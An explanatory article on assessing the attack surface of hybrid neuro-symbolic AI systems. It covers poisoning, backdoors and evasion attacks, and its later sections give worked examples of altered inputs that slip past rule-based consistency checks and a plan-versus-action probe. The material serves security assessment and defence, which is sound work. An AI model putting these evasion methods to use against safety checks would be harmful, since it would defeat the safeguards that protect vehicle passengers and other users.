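# The attack surface of hybrid neuro-symbolic AI systems

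## What hybrid systems are made of and what an attack surface is

In a hybrid neuro-symbolic system, or hybrid system for short, a neural network and a symbolic reasoner or planner jointly produce the output. The network processes raw input such as camera images, sound or ordinary text, and the reasoner or planner applies explicit rules to what the network finds. Researchers have built such systems since the 1990s, and interest has grown since large language models made neural networks' weakness at strict reasoning widely known. Many people who work on hybrid systems expect them to be harder to attack than a neural network alone, but others think the connection between the two parts gives attackers another target.

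### The parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software compares the network's outputs with the correct ones over many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the difference. A network can learn to tell a handwritten 5 from a 6 this way, without anyone writing rules for it. What it learns is stored in the weights, where people cannot easily read it. The output is usually a set of probabilities, such as 0.97 for "this is a 5" and the remaining 0.03 spread over the other digits.

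A symbolic program consists of explicit rules and facts that a person can read and edit, such as "if the light is red, the vehicle must brake", written in a language with a fixed meaning. A reasoner is software that applies the program to the facts at hand and derives what follows. The overview *Neurosymbolic AI* (2023) distinguishes perception, which turns sensory input into symbols, from cognition, which connects those symbols to knowledge about the world. It argues for keeping cognition explicit so that people can trace and audit a decision.

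A solver decides whether a set of formal statements can all be true at once, or finds values that satisfy them or proofs of them. Some solvers handle problems with millions of variables. A planner takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions with their conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal.

The network and the program need a shared vocabulary of concepts, which are intermediate symbols, such as "red light", that the network predicts and the rules use. The interface is the point where network outputs become symbols for the reasoner, or where the reasoner's results return to the network. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for the interface. The outputs must be in a form that the symbolic part can process, and the symbols must have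 compatible meanings in both parts. The form is easy to check, but the meaning is much harder to check because a number between 0 and 1 labelled "red light" looks the same whether or not the network has learned to detect red lights.

Researchers disagree about which systems count as neuro-symbolic. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count a method only if it contains symbolic structures with defined operations and those operations take part in training or use. This excludes a chatbot that looks up documents, unless it outputs something like a query, program, plan or proof that other software executes or checks. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, use a broader definition that includes the code interpreters inside language-model products, though they concede that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the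 same way as a solver. The broader definition is probably the better starting point for a security assessment, because a component can be attacked whether or not it meets the narrower one.

### Three ways of joining them

The lightest way to combine a network with rules is to use the rules only during training. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The designer adds a term to the loss that grows when the outputs break a rule, so training pushes the weights towards outputs that are consistent with the rules as well as correct. Semantic Loss, a method from 2018, treats the outputs as probabilities and increases the penalty as they become less likely to satisfy the rule. Logic Tensor Networks uses degrees of truth instead, so a formula can be mostly true.

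A network trained this way can run afterwards without a reasoner. It is then only marginally a hybrid system, because the rules shaped the network but take no part in computing its answers and cannot block a bad one. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it, because a penalty permits trade-offs and does not guarantee compliance on future inputs. Belle and Marcus, who favour hybrid systems, concede that knowledge written into a loss function may not hold after training.

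DeepProbLog, also from 2018, keeps the program in place when the system is in use. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language with probabilities, by letting a network supply some of those probabilities. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, write the calculation as

$$P(y \mid x, c) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[\mathcal{K}(z, c) \models y]$$

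Here $x$ is the image, $z$ a concept that the network might assign to it, $c$ any information that arrives separately, and $\mathcal{K}$ the symbolic program. The bracket equals 1 if the program derives the answer $y$ from $z$ and $c$, and 0 otherwise. For each answer, the system adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that lead to it, then picks the answer with the largest total.

Suppose a network reads a handwritten digit and a program adds 8 to it. If the network assigns probability 0.9 to "5" and 0.1 to "7", the program returns 13 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1. It cannot return 40, whatever the picture contains, because no single digit plus 8 makes 40. Most of the hope that hybrid systems can serve as a defence is based on this limit on what the program can return.

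The designer of such a system normally labels only the final answers (for example, that the digit in a picture plus 8 equals 13), not the digits. The training signal passes back through the logic to the network, so training does not directly test whether the network's "5" means a five.

Scallop, which builds on the database language Datalog, works similarly but calculates only the $k$ most probable proofs of each answer (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025, *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*). If the task is to add two handwritten digits, each combination that gives the right sum is one proof, and at $k=1$ only the most likely combination counts. Scallop limits the proofs because the number of combinations grows fast, and earlier systems timed out on larger problems.

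The newest arrangement puts a language model in front of a solver or planner. The model translates ordinary language into formulas, rules or planning problems, a step called formalization, and the symbolic software computes the result. Logic-LM (2023) does this for logic puzzles and similar questions. Belle and Marcus describe a similar early commercial system, the ChatGPT extension of the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, which turned a question about the distance between Chicago and Tokyo into a symbolic lookup instead of having the language model produce the number. With a planner, the model writes down the situation, the goal and the actions, and the planner searches for a plan.

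The interface here carries formal text, whereas DeepProbLog's carries a table of probabilities. A solver can therefore return an answer that is valid for the text it received, even if that text misstates the user's question.

### Where such systems are in use

In 2026 the language-model arrangement is the most common. According to Marra and colleagues, frontier models already use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers, both while answering and as a source of training signal. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical olympiad problems, a language model feeds a search for proofs, which the proof assistant Lean then verifies. Amazon has used hybrid methods in its Vulcan warehouse robots and Rufus shopping assistant. In protein design, researchers combine learned models with constraint solvers because a useful protein may have to meet several requirements at once, which is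 hard to do by sampling from a network alone.

Robotics and autonomous driving appear in the same paper more as natural test cases than as finished products. Security is another active research area. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (2025) classifies 103 publications. Of these, 77 describe a real interaction between a neural network and a symbolic part, and the survey includes the other 26 for comparison.

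### The vocabulary of attack

The attack surface of a system is all the components, connections and data through which an attacker can influence the system or extract information from it. Adding a reasoner to a neural network nearly always enlarges the attack surface, because it adds a program that somebody could alter and a new interface. The number of places open to attack doesn't determine how much an attack achieves at each one, and one can rise while the other falls.

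A trust boundary is a line in a system where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part. In a hybrid system, an important trust boundary runs through the interface. The camera image is untrusted because anyone can put a sticker on a traffic sign, while the rules come from the system's own engineers. Concepts derived from the image cross the interface to the reasoner, which applies those rules. If the reasoner receives "no red light", it typically has no other view of the street to check that against.

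An attacker's capabilities depend on their position relative to such lines. Corallo and colleagues assume a malicious supplier of training data who can change some images and their labels, but not the program, the separate context or the training procedure. Results about this attacker apply poorly, if at all, to someone with write access to the rules.

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that the system errs. The change is often too small for a person to notice. A poisoning attack changes training data, rules or stored facts before the system goes into use. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Attackers commonly plant one by poisoning a fraction of the training data. Since the system works normally on inputs without the trigger, an ordinary accuracy test will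 not reveal the backdoor.

Researchers usually measure an attack's effectiveness by its success rate, the share of eligible inputs on which it produces the result the attacker wants. This rate depends heavily on which inputs are eligible and which results count as success. Corallo and colleagues count only inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before they added the trigger. For an attack with a chosen target output, they also exclude inputs whose correct answer was already the target, and only that exact output counts as success. For an attack without a target, any wrong answer counts, which is much easier to achieve.

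Richards and colleagues instead measure the fraction of the original accuracy that the attack destroys, so a drop from 80% to 20% accuracy scores 75%. Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### A driving example

A small driving system illustrates how to follow an attack from input to output. It comes from *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), which studies how to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the result. The system passes a single dashcam image to two neural networks. An object detector estimates whether the image contains a red light and whether there is a car in front. An action selector estimates whether the vehicle should brake or accelerate.

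The symbolic program has two rules:

- If there is a red light or a car in front, the vehicle must brake.
- The vehicle either brakes or accelerates, and never does both or neither.

The output of the whole system is one number, the probability that the outputs of the two networks satisfy both rules.

In this design, the action selector chooses the action from the image, and the symbolic part only uses its rules to score how well that action fits the detected objects. If the detector finds a red light and the selector accelerates, the outputs break a rule and the score falls. But if the detector misses the light and the selector accelerates, the outputs are consistent, and the vehicle runs the red light with both rules satisfied. Both networks take the same image, so a single altered image could in principle cause both errors.

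### The claim that rules make a system robust

Researchers have come to expect more robustness from hybrid systems over time. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) described the field's aim as joining robust learning in networks with reasoning and explainability through symbols, which attributes the robustness mostly to the neural side. In *Towards Cognitive AI Systems*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) expected the combination itself to improve robustness and trustworthiness. Belle and Marcus call hybrid approaches the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, but caution that they are not a magic solution to trustworthiness.

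There are reasonable grounds for this. Rules limit the outputs a system can give, as with the sum that cannot come out at 40, so an attacker cannot get a forbidden output while the program is intact and enforced. Several studies also found that hybrid systems coped better with noisy data or with conditions unlike those in training. Marra and colleagues make a careful case for "shields", decision layers that check a proposed action against a formal specification and can reject or repair it. The guarantee shields provide is relative to the specification and depends on assumptions about perception.

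Some of the enthusiasm for hybrid systems is about using them to defend computer networks. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that symbolic mechanisms can make intrusion detection more robust against new attacks or variations of old ones. That may well be right, but it does not tell an assessor how hard it would be to fool the detection system itself.

In *An Introduction of Neuro-Symbolic AI and Its Significance for Cybersecurity*, a blog post for the RSA security conference, Dommari makes the defensive argument most directly, saying that attackers must trick both the pattern layer and the rule layer. In many designs, however, the two layers don't judge the input independently, because the rule layer gets its facts from the pattern layer. An attacker who controls those facts may not need to trick the rule layer separately. The argument is somewhat stronger where the rules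 also use information the attacker cannot reach, like the separate 8 in the addition task.

In *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, Teso (2019) warned that constraints can even spread the damage from one fooled network to other outputs. Corallo and colleagues object to inferring robustness to attack from robustness to noise, because an adversary searches for a system's weak point and noise does not. They add that the interface gives the adversary another target. They also point to reasoning shortcuts, in which concepts have the wrong meanings but still give correct answers under the rules. An attacker might exploit these shortcuts without ever producing a visible inconsistency.

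For a long time neither side had much evidence to test its view against. Richards and colleagues found many claims about the trustworthiness of hybrid systems but few broad experiments, and their own comparison with purely neural models gave mixed results. In backdoor experiments by Corallo and colleagues, the hybrid system did better on average, but its advantage depended heavily on whether the rules allowed the attacker's chosen output.

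## Listing the components, connections and data flows an attacker can reach

How much the rules restrict an attacker depends on where the attacker gets in. Someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign can change only what the network sees, and the rules still apply to the result. Someone who can edit the rule file faces no such limit. An assessor therefore needs a list of the ways in before testing any of them, and the practical way to make one is to follow the data:

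1. Draw every component, with an arrow for each flow of data between them. Include flows that exist only during training or when an engineer updates the rules.
2. Mark the trust boundaries.
3. For each component and arrow, note who can write to it and who can read from it.
4. Record the harm that a change at each point could do to the final output.

The third step applies to reading as well as writing, though reading is easy to forget. Read access to the rules can help an attacker even though it changes nothing. Corallo and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the symbolic program can calculate which output the rules make easiest to force, and choose that output before poisoning any images. The attacker doesn't need to know which values the separate context usually takes, because assuming that all are equally likely gives a reasonable estimate.

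### A metric from ordinary software

Software engineers had to list what an attacker can reach well before hybrid systems attracted much attention. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing two versions of a system by counting attack opportunities, rather than counting bugs in the code or published vulnerability reports as others did. They described these opportunities along three dimensions: targets and enablers, channels and protocols, and access rights.

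Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, developed this into a calculation over methods, channels and data. An attacker connects through a channel such as a network socket, invokes a method such as a function in the programming interface, and sends or receives data items such as input strings. The calculation includes both incoming and outgoing data because attacks can use either. A buffer overflow uses an overlong input to overwrite memory, while a symlink attack relies on the system writing to a file that the attacker has secretly redirected.

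Each method, channel or data item that an attacker can use contributes its damage potential divided by the effort needed to use it. The metric adds these ratios up separately for the three kinds of resource:

$$\left(\sum_{m \in M}\frac{d(m)}{e(m)},\ \sum_{c \in C}\frac{d(c)}{e(c)},\ \sum_{i \in I}\frac{d(i)}{e(i)}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of methods, $C$ the set of channels and $I$ the set of data items; $d$ is damage potential and $e$ is effort. A method that runs with root privilege (full control of the computer) has more damage potential than one without it. The access rights an attacker must first obtain are a measure of effort.

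Suppose an assessor gives a rule file 10 for damage and 10 for effort, and a camera 6 for damage and 1 for effort. Dividing damage by effort gives a contribution of 1 for the rule file and 6 for the camera, although a change to the rules would do more harm. These numbers are invented, and real ones would also be matters of judgement, but the method requires the assessor to estimate both damage and effort explicitly.

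The metric only partly applies to hybrid systems. Privilege is a reasonable guide to damage in a web server, but a network that detects red lights may have few privileges on the vehicle's computer and still determine whether the car stops. Its damage potential depends on how the rules use its output, so the assessor has to trace that output through the program.

### Mapping the driving system

In the driving system from Manginas and colleagues, the object detector network passes the program one number for a red light and one for a car in front. The action selector network passes it one number for braking and one for accelerating. The program outputs a single score. These flows depend on two sets of labelled training images, two files of weights, the rule file and the reasoner's software.

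Anyone beside the road can change what the camera records with a sticker, a lamp or a parked van. A labelling contractor could change the training data. Only the manufacturer's engineers should be able to change the rules, but anyone who breaks into the update system can change them too. Other software in the vehicle might also reach the connection between the detector and the program, and could then replace the detector's numbers without changing the image.

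The harm depends on where the attacker intervenes. An altered image can hide one red light from the detector, whereas deleting the braking rule lets acceleration pass the check on every journey. A false red light can also be dangerous, even though it seems the safer error, because a deployed vehicle would have to respond to a low score. If it responds by stopping, an attacker who can make the two networks disagree can stop the car in traffic.

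Counted coarsely, this system has seven places to attack: the image, the training data, the weights, the numbers passed to the program, the rules, the reasoner and the final score. If the assessor counts the two training sets, the two weight files and the four numbers individually, the total rises to twelve, although the system is the same. A sensible convention is to split a part only when different people can write to its pieces or when changing one piece has different consequences from changing another.

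Recording the harm can take work even when the list is short. In a larger driving task, Corallo and colleagues use a network that predicts 21 yes-or-no concepts from a traffic scene, and a program that derives which of four actions apply (forward, stop, left and right). Under the published rules, the car moves forward if there is a reason to go and none to stop, and stops if there is a reason to stop and none to go. If there are reasons for both, the program marks the situation as invalid and derives neither action.

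Let $g$ be the probability of a reason to go and $s$ the probability of a reason to stop. Treat the two as independent, and leave obstacles and turns aside. Then

$$P(\text{forward}) = g(1-s), \qquad P(\text{stop}) = (1-g)s$$

and the remaining case in which both reasons are present, with probability $gs$, supports no action. Forward beats stop whenever $g$ is larger than $s$. With $g = 0.95$ and $s = 0.90$, forward gets 0.095 and stop gets 0.045, so the car drives on although the network is 90% sure that there is a reason to stop. An attacker would not need to hide the red light from this program, because a false reason to go, held with slightly more confidence, would be enough. This follows from the rules on paper, and Corallo and colleagues did not test it as an attack. But an assessor who had recorded only "attacker hides the red light" would have missed it.

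### Flows that exist only at the interface

The interface between the neural and symbolic sides takes different forms, each with its own data flows. Mättas and colleagues catalogue nine patterns, including rules that shape training, filters that block forbidden outputs, solvers that call a network for a subtask, and workflows in which people revise the rules. Pryor and Getoor (2025), in *Neural-Symbolic Architectural Axioms of Integration*, sort interfaces by what the two sides share. Both sides may use the same variables, or the same parameters, such as the probability attached to a fact, or the network may write the structure of the symbolic program.

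Each of these designs needs a shared vocabulary, and a table or piece of code that maps each of the network's outputs to a symbol. An attacker who swaps two entries leaves the weights and the rules intact, so a test of either alone finds nothing wrong. In the small driving system, swapping "red light" with "car in front" would do nothing, because both require braking. Swapping "brake" with "accelerate", however, would make the program give a good score to a car that runs the light. The vocabulary also limits what the reasoner can take into account. The driving system has no symbol for a flooded road, so no rule can apply to one.

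Concept labels are a second addition, found only in some systems. Where annotators label the concepts in each training image as well as the final answer, they can corrupt both in a way that remains consistent with the rules. Corallo and colleagues limited their attacker to the final labels and left this stronger attacker for future work. Concept labels give the network direct evidence of what each symbol should mean, but a designer who collects them also has to trust whoever supplies them.

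Confidence scores cross the interface in systems like DeepProbLog. When a network classifies images on its own, usually only the highest score determines the answer, but the lower scores can also matter when a program adds up probabilities. Pryor and Getoor give an example of adding two handwritten digits. The network assigns 0.9 to "3" and 0.1 to "8" for the first image, and 0.8 to "5" and 0.2 to "9" for the second. If the interface passes only the top choices, the program receives 3 and 5 and returns 8. If it passes all the scores, the sum 8 gets probability 0.72, and the rest goes to 12 (0.18), 13 (0.08) and 17 (0.02). Passing only the top choices gives an attacker less to adjust, but the reasoner then can't take into account how uncertain the network was.

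When a language model feeds a solver, the corresponding flow is the formalization. Pryor and Getoor classify the link in Logic-LM as a structure interface because the symbolic program changes with every question. This blurs the trust boundary between untrusted input and trusted rules, because a sentence from an untrusted source can become a premise in the program. Ordinary translation errors enter at the same point.

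Some systems also send the solver's results back to the model. Mättas and colleagues describe loops in which the neural and symbolic parts exchange candidate answers, feedback and repairs until an answer passes. A solver's error message looks like trusted tool output, but it may repeat names or phrases from the original question. If users can see these messages, they may also learn which statements the rules reject. An attacker can use a loop with no limit on repairs to overload the solver.

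Training through the rules creates a less visible data flow. Suppose the addition task pairs a picture of a 5 with a separate 8, so the correct label is 13. If an attacker changes the label to 15, only the digit 7 can produce it, so the gradient (the signal used to adjust the network's weights) pushes the network towards calling this picture a 7. The program has in effect derived a false digit label from the false sum, which is all the attacker supplied. A label of 40 would give the network no digit to move towards, because no digit plus 8 makes 40.

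In systems with degrees of truth, the formula for "and" determines which concepts a corrupted label can reach, though designers normally choose it to make training work. Pryor and Getoor compare three common choices. If concept A has the value 0.3 and concept B has 0.6, Gödel logic takes the smaller number, 0.3, and sends a gradient only to A. Product logic multiplies them to get 0.18 and sends a gradient to both. Łukasiewicz logic takes the sum minus 1, or zero if that is negative. Here the result is zero, so neither concept receives a gradient.

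Many solvers provide no gradients, so training relies on rewards, such as one given when the solver accepts the model's answer. The solver's verdict is then an input to training, and anyone who can influence it can influence the model's weights.

### What joining takes away

Replacing a learned part with fixed rules can also close an entry point. Corallo and colleagues built each of their comparison pairs around the same image-processing network. The purely neural version uses a learned output layer to convert the network's internal representation into an answer, while the hybrid version has a fixed program in place of that layer. Poisoned labels can teach the learned layer to give any answer when the trigger is present, even an impossible one such as "drive forward and stop". In the hybrid, the attacker has to manipulate the concepts instead and can get only answers the program allows.

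This benefit depends on the design. The driving system from Manginas and colleagues still uses a learned network to select actions, so the rules were added without removing anything. A language model that uses a solver no longer computes the answer itself, but if it then rewrites the solver's result for the user, a learned component again produces the final output.

Some systems use rules only to build or train a network. In KBANN, a method from 1994, software turns each rule into a unit of the network and each dependency into a weighted connection, and no reasoner runs afterwards. Changing the rule file after training therefore has no effect until the next build. Other methods extract rules from a trained network so that people can inspect it. These rules only approximate what the network does, so an auditor who reads them could miss a backdoor that the extraction didn't capture.

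### Four designs compared

The table lists entry points for four common designs. It leaves out the final output, which every design has. The logic-program column assumes training through the rules, as in DeepProbLog. "Sometimes" means that only some systems of that type have the entry point.

| Entry point | Pure network | Purely symbolic system | Network feeding a logic program | Language model writing for a solver |
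|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input at the time of use | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Training data and final labels | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Network weights | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Learned layer that gives the final answer | yes | no | no | no |
| Rules and stored facts | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reasoner or solver software | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Vocabulary shared by network and rules | no | no | yes | yes |
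| Concept labels | no | no | sometimes | no |
| Confidence scores passed to the rules | no | no | yes | no |
| Formalization by a model | no | no | no | yes |
| Solver feedback to the network | no | no | no | sometimes |
| Training signal passed through the rules | no | no | yes | sometimes |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **8 or 9** | **7 to 9** |

The hybrids have about twice as many entry points as the pure network, but the exact totals mean little because they depend on how components are grouped. The final layer of a network is normally stored with the other weights, and counting them together would reduce the pure network's total to three. Counting all training labels together would remove the separate entry for concept labels.

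Published lists vary for the same reason. According to Corallo and colleagues, Manoj Parmar's paper *Safety, security, and cognitive risks in neuro-symbolic AI* (June 2026) divides the attack surface of a hybrid system into five layers: neural perception, symbolic knowledge, reasoning, orchestration and data. Orchestration usually means the software that runs the parts in order and passes data between them. No layer is specifically for the interface, so an assessor who uses the layers as headings has to decide whether to list a confidence score under perception or orchestration. Corallo and colleagues consider the paper a useful threat model but note that it does not test how established hybrid systems behave under actual attacks.

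*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical agents built on large general-purpose models, lists twelve attack surfaces, grouped into five layers for readability. It assigns each attack to the surface it corrupts first. A sticker that causes a false entry in a robot's model of its surroundings belongs under sensors, while writing the false entry directly belongs under world state. This convention is worth adopting for hybrid systems, because one altered image can corrupt the concepts, the derived facts and the answer, and would otherwise be listed three times.

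### Why a count is not a risk estimate

Howard and colleagues used the number of attack opportunities to indicate how likely a successful attack is. They compared versions of one system along fixed dimensions, where the entry points added in a new version are at least similar in kind to the old ones. The columns above describe different kinds of system, so a count of eight in one column and four in another does not mean that the first system faces twice the danger.

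Who can reach an entry point and what they can change through it matter more than the total number of entry points. The vocabulary table in a vehicle is a serious target, but an attacker who can edit it can probably edit the rules and weights too, so listing it separately adds little to the estimated risk. The camera is a single entry point in every version of the system, and anyone on the street can reach it. Merging two internal files would lower the count without making the vehicle any safer from someone who uses tape to alter the camera's input.

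Adding an entry point can even improve security. Corallo and colleagues suggest giving single-image systems a trusted source of context that restricts which answers the rules allow. In a car, this might be a radio message from the traffic light giving its current colour. The system would gain a receiver and a channel, which both go on the assessor's list, but someone who can alter only the camera image could no longer make the program wrongly conclude that the light is green. This protection works only while the attacker cannot forge the message, so the assessor needs to ask the same two questions about the new items as about the others.

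## Measuring how a disturbed input travels through the rules

Almost anyone can reach the input of a deployed system, so an assessor usually tests it first. For a network on its own, the test measures how often a small change to an image leads to a wrong answer. In a hybrid system, the change can make the network output a wrong concept, which the rules then process to produce an answer. The same true rule can correct the error in some cases and turn one wrong concept into two in others.

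### Two digits that must add up to 5

Teso illustrated this with a system that reads two handwritten digits, each between 1 and 4, under the rule that they sum to 5. The valid answers are (1,4), (2,3), (3,2) and (4,1). The first image shows a 1, and the network gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and "2" a probability of 0.1. The second image shows a 4, but it is so unclear that the network gives all four digits almost equal probabilities, about 0.251 for "4" and about 0.2497 for each of the others.

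Without the rule, the system takes the likeliest digit for each image and answers (1,4), with a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.251 = 0.226. With the rule, it discards every pair that doesn't sum to 5 and rescales the rest:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \text{sum is } 5) = \frac{p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)}{Z}$$

Here $Z$, the total probability of the valid pairs before rescaling, is 0.251. Nearly all of it comes from (1,4), so with clean images the rule helps by raising the probability of the correct answer to about 0.9.

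Now an attacker alters the first image so that the network assigns a probability of only 0.1 to "1" and 0.9 to "2", and leaves the second image unchanged. The system without the rule answers (2,4), with one digit wrong. The system with the rule can't return (2,4), because those digits sum to 6. It answers (2,3) with probability about 0.9, and both digits are wrong.

The rule holds for these images, since 1 and 4 sum to 5. It implies that (2,4) contains an error, but not which digit is wrong, so the system chooses a correction by comparing probabilities. For the first image, the network now rates "1" nine times less likely than "2", which makes (1,4) much less probable than (2,4). (2,3) is almost as probable as (2,4), because the network gives 3 and 4 nearly equal probability for the second image. The system therefore chooses (2,3), which replaces the correct 4 and leaves the original error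 in place.

A clearer second image would reverse the result. Suppose the network gave "4" a probability of 0.97 and each other digit 0.01. Under the same attack, (1,4) would get 0.097 before rescaling and (2,3) would get 0.009. The system would then answer (1,4) with probability 0.92, so the rule would have undone the attack. In general, the false pair wins when the attacked network's odds for "2" over "1" exceed the odds for "4" over "3" in the other image. The attack's 9 to 1 odds are therefore high enough when the second image is a near tie, but not when it favors "4" by 97 to 1.

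Enforcing the rule also removes a warning sign. Anyone who checked the answer (2,4) would notice that it breaks the rule, but (2,3) satisfies it. An engineer could log $Z$ instead, since a low value means the network's outputs fit the rule badly. In Teso's example, however, $Z$ barely moves, from 0.2509 to 0.2498. With the clear 4 it would fall from 0.874 to 0.106, but in that case the rule repairs the error anyway.

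Teso concluded that strengthening one network is not enough, because fooling any of the networks may corrupt any subset of the outputs, depending on the rules. He chose his numbers to illustrate this, so an assessor can't use them to estimate how often it happens in trained systems. The attacks that Richards and colleagues ran on Scallop models do provide evidence about that.

### Whether the rules add fragility of their own

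*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) offers a more reassuring result. In Chen and Zhao's design, a network predicts an object's attributes, such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit (a network of sums and products learned from data) uses them to predict a class. For example, red, circle and slash together indicate a no-entry sign. They prove that an attack on the network can shift the distribution over classes by no more than the sum of the shifts in the individual attributes, so the circuit adds no fragility of its own. They measure these shifts by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. The proof assumes that the attributes are independent of one another given the image.

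This doesn't contradict Teso's example, where the attack shifts both the distribution for the first digit and the distribution over valid pairs by 0.8. The number of wrong digits doubles, but total variation distance doesn't count wrong digits.

The bound fails for some systems that discard invalid combinations and rescale the remaining probabilities. Suppose the network misreads the second image, with 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "4", and gives the first image 0.98 for "1" and 0.02 for "2". After applying the rule, the system still assigns the right answer, (1,4), a probability of 0.84. If an attacker moves the first image's probabilities by 0.08, to 0.90 and 0.10, the pairs (1,4) and (2,3) tie at 0.5 each. The 0.08 shift in one concept changes the answer's probability by about 0.34. Before relying on Chen and Zhao's bound, an assessor should find out whether the system rescales in this way.

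Chen and Zhao also modified their design so that it tolerates some wrong attributes. If an attack makes the network report a blue circle with a slash, the modified system still counts this towards "no entry", because only the colour is off. Let $d$ be the smallest number of attributes in which any two classes differ. The system can then absorb

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong attributes, which is the same arithmetic as in an error-correcting code. In tests on image classification, this version resisted three types of attack better than comparable models and stayed accurate on clean images, though Chen and Zhao show that there is a trade-off between the two.

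The formula also shows why Teso's rule can't be relied on to repair an error. Any two of its valid pairs differ in both digits, so $d = 2$ and $r = 0$. The rule can therefore detect one wrong digit but can't identify which digit is wrong.

### The driving check under attack

In the driving system from Manginas and colleagues, the rules only score the chosen action. They hold if the vehicle brakes, or if it accelerates on a clear road. Treating braking and accelerating as a single two-way choice, the score is

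$$P = (1-\text{car})(1-\text{red})(\text{accelerate}) + \text{brake}$$

where each word stands for a probability from one of the networks. Manginas and colleagues work through a case with 0.8 for a car in front, 0.6 for a red light, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating. The score is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.724. They treat the rules as satisfied when the score is above 0.5.

The result depends on treating "brake" and "accelerate" as a two-way choice. If software treated them as two independent yes-or-no variables, it would also allow for the vehicle doing both or neither, and the same four numbers would give 0.497. The same image therefore passes under one encoding and narrowly fails under the other, even though the networks and the written rules are identical.

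The two attacked cases in the table are illustrations with chosen numbers. Manginas and colleagues did not measure them.

| Case | Car in front | Red light | Brake | Accelerate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.724 |
| Attack changes the action only | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.356 |
| Attack changes the action and both detections | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.867 |

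When the attack changes only the action, the score falls below 0.5 and the check detects the violation. When the altered image also suppresses both detections, the check passes while the vehicle accelerates towards a red light. The attacked image then scores 0.867, higher than the clean image's 0.724, so any threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject the clean image.

The attacker doesn't even need to push the detections as low as 0.1. Rearranging the formula gives the probability of a violation:

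$$1 - P = \text{accelerate} \times \big[1 - (1-\text{car})(1-\text{red})\big]$$

The bracketed term is the probability of at least one reason to brake. With "accelerate" at 0.7, lowering the two detections to 0.45 each brings the score to 0.51, which passes even though the probability of a reason to brake is still 70% according to the detector's outputs.

This check fails because it uses the same input as the system it checks. It can detect when the two networks disagree, but an attacker who controls the image may be able to make them agree on a false description of the street.

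### Attacks that stay consistent with the rules

Researchers have tested whether one altered image can change several outputs in a coordinated way. An early paper, *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021), describes attacks designed to fool the classifiers for chosen concepts without much reducing the accuracy of the others. It notes that noise added to defeat one classifier may affect others, even when the concepts are unrelated. An attacker therefore has to control these side effects, and a consistency check might catch any that remain.

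In *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022) measured how often an attack produces labels that break a consistency rule. They attacked networks that list all the objects in a photograph, and took their rules from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Under these rules, a network that reports "wheeled vehicle" must also report at least one specific kind, such as "bicycle". An attack that removes only "bicycle" can leave "wheeled vehicle" without a specific kind to support it, which the consistency check flags.

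On one network and one photo collection, a check of the labels against the whole hierarchy flagged 71.9% of the successful attacks that ignored all labels but the chosen one. It flagged more, 94.9%, of those that held the other labels fixed as a precaution, because the fixed labels still conflicted with the changed one. Mahmood and Elhamifar then had the attack change the related labels too, just enough to keep the hierarchy consistent, and the check flagged none of these attacks. Across three networks and two photo collections, the attacks removed the chosen label from between 93.3% and 100% of the images.

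These attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.004, which is about one brightness step in an ordinary digital image if the values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. The networks were purely neural and the check came afterwards, but the driving system uses its rules in much the same way.

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) found in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* that logical constraints were effective at detecting altered images, especially when the attacker didn't know the constraints. Such secrecy offers little protection in a vehicle, since anyone can guess that the rules require braking at a red light.

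Newer systems that write out their reasoning have a similar weakness. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a probe that compares a robot model's written plan with its actions. At a 5% false alarm rate, the probe caught every attack that swapped object names in the text. It caught only 19% to 38% of cases in which a standard gradient-based attack altered the camera image, even at a 10% false alarm rate. One attack adapted to the probe made altered cases look less suspicious than clean ones on average, much as the driving score rises from 0.724 to 0.867.

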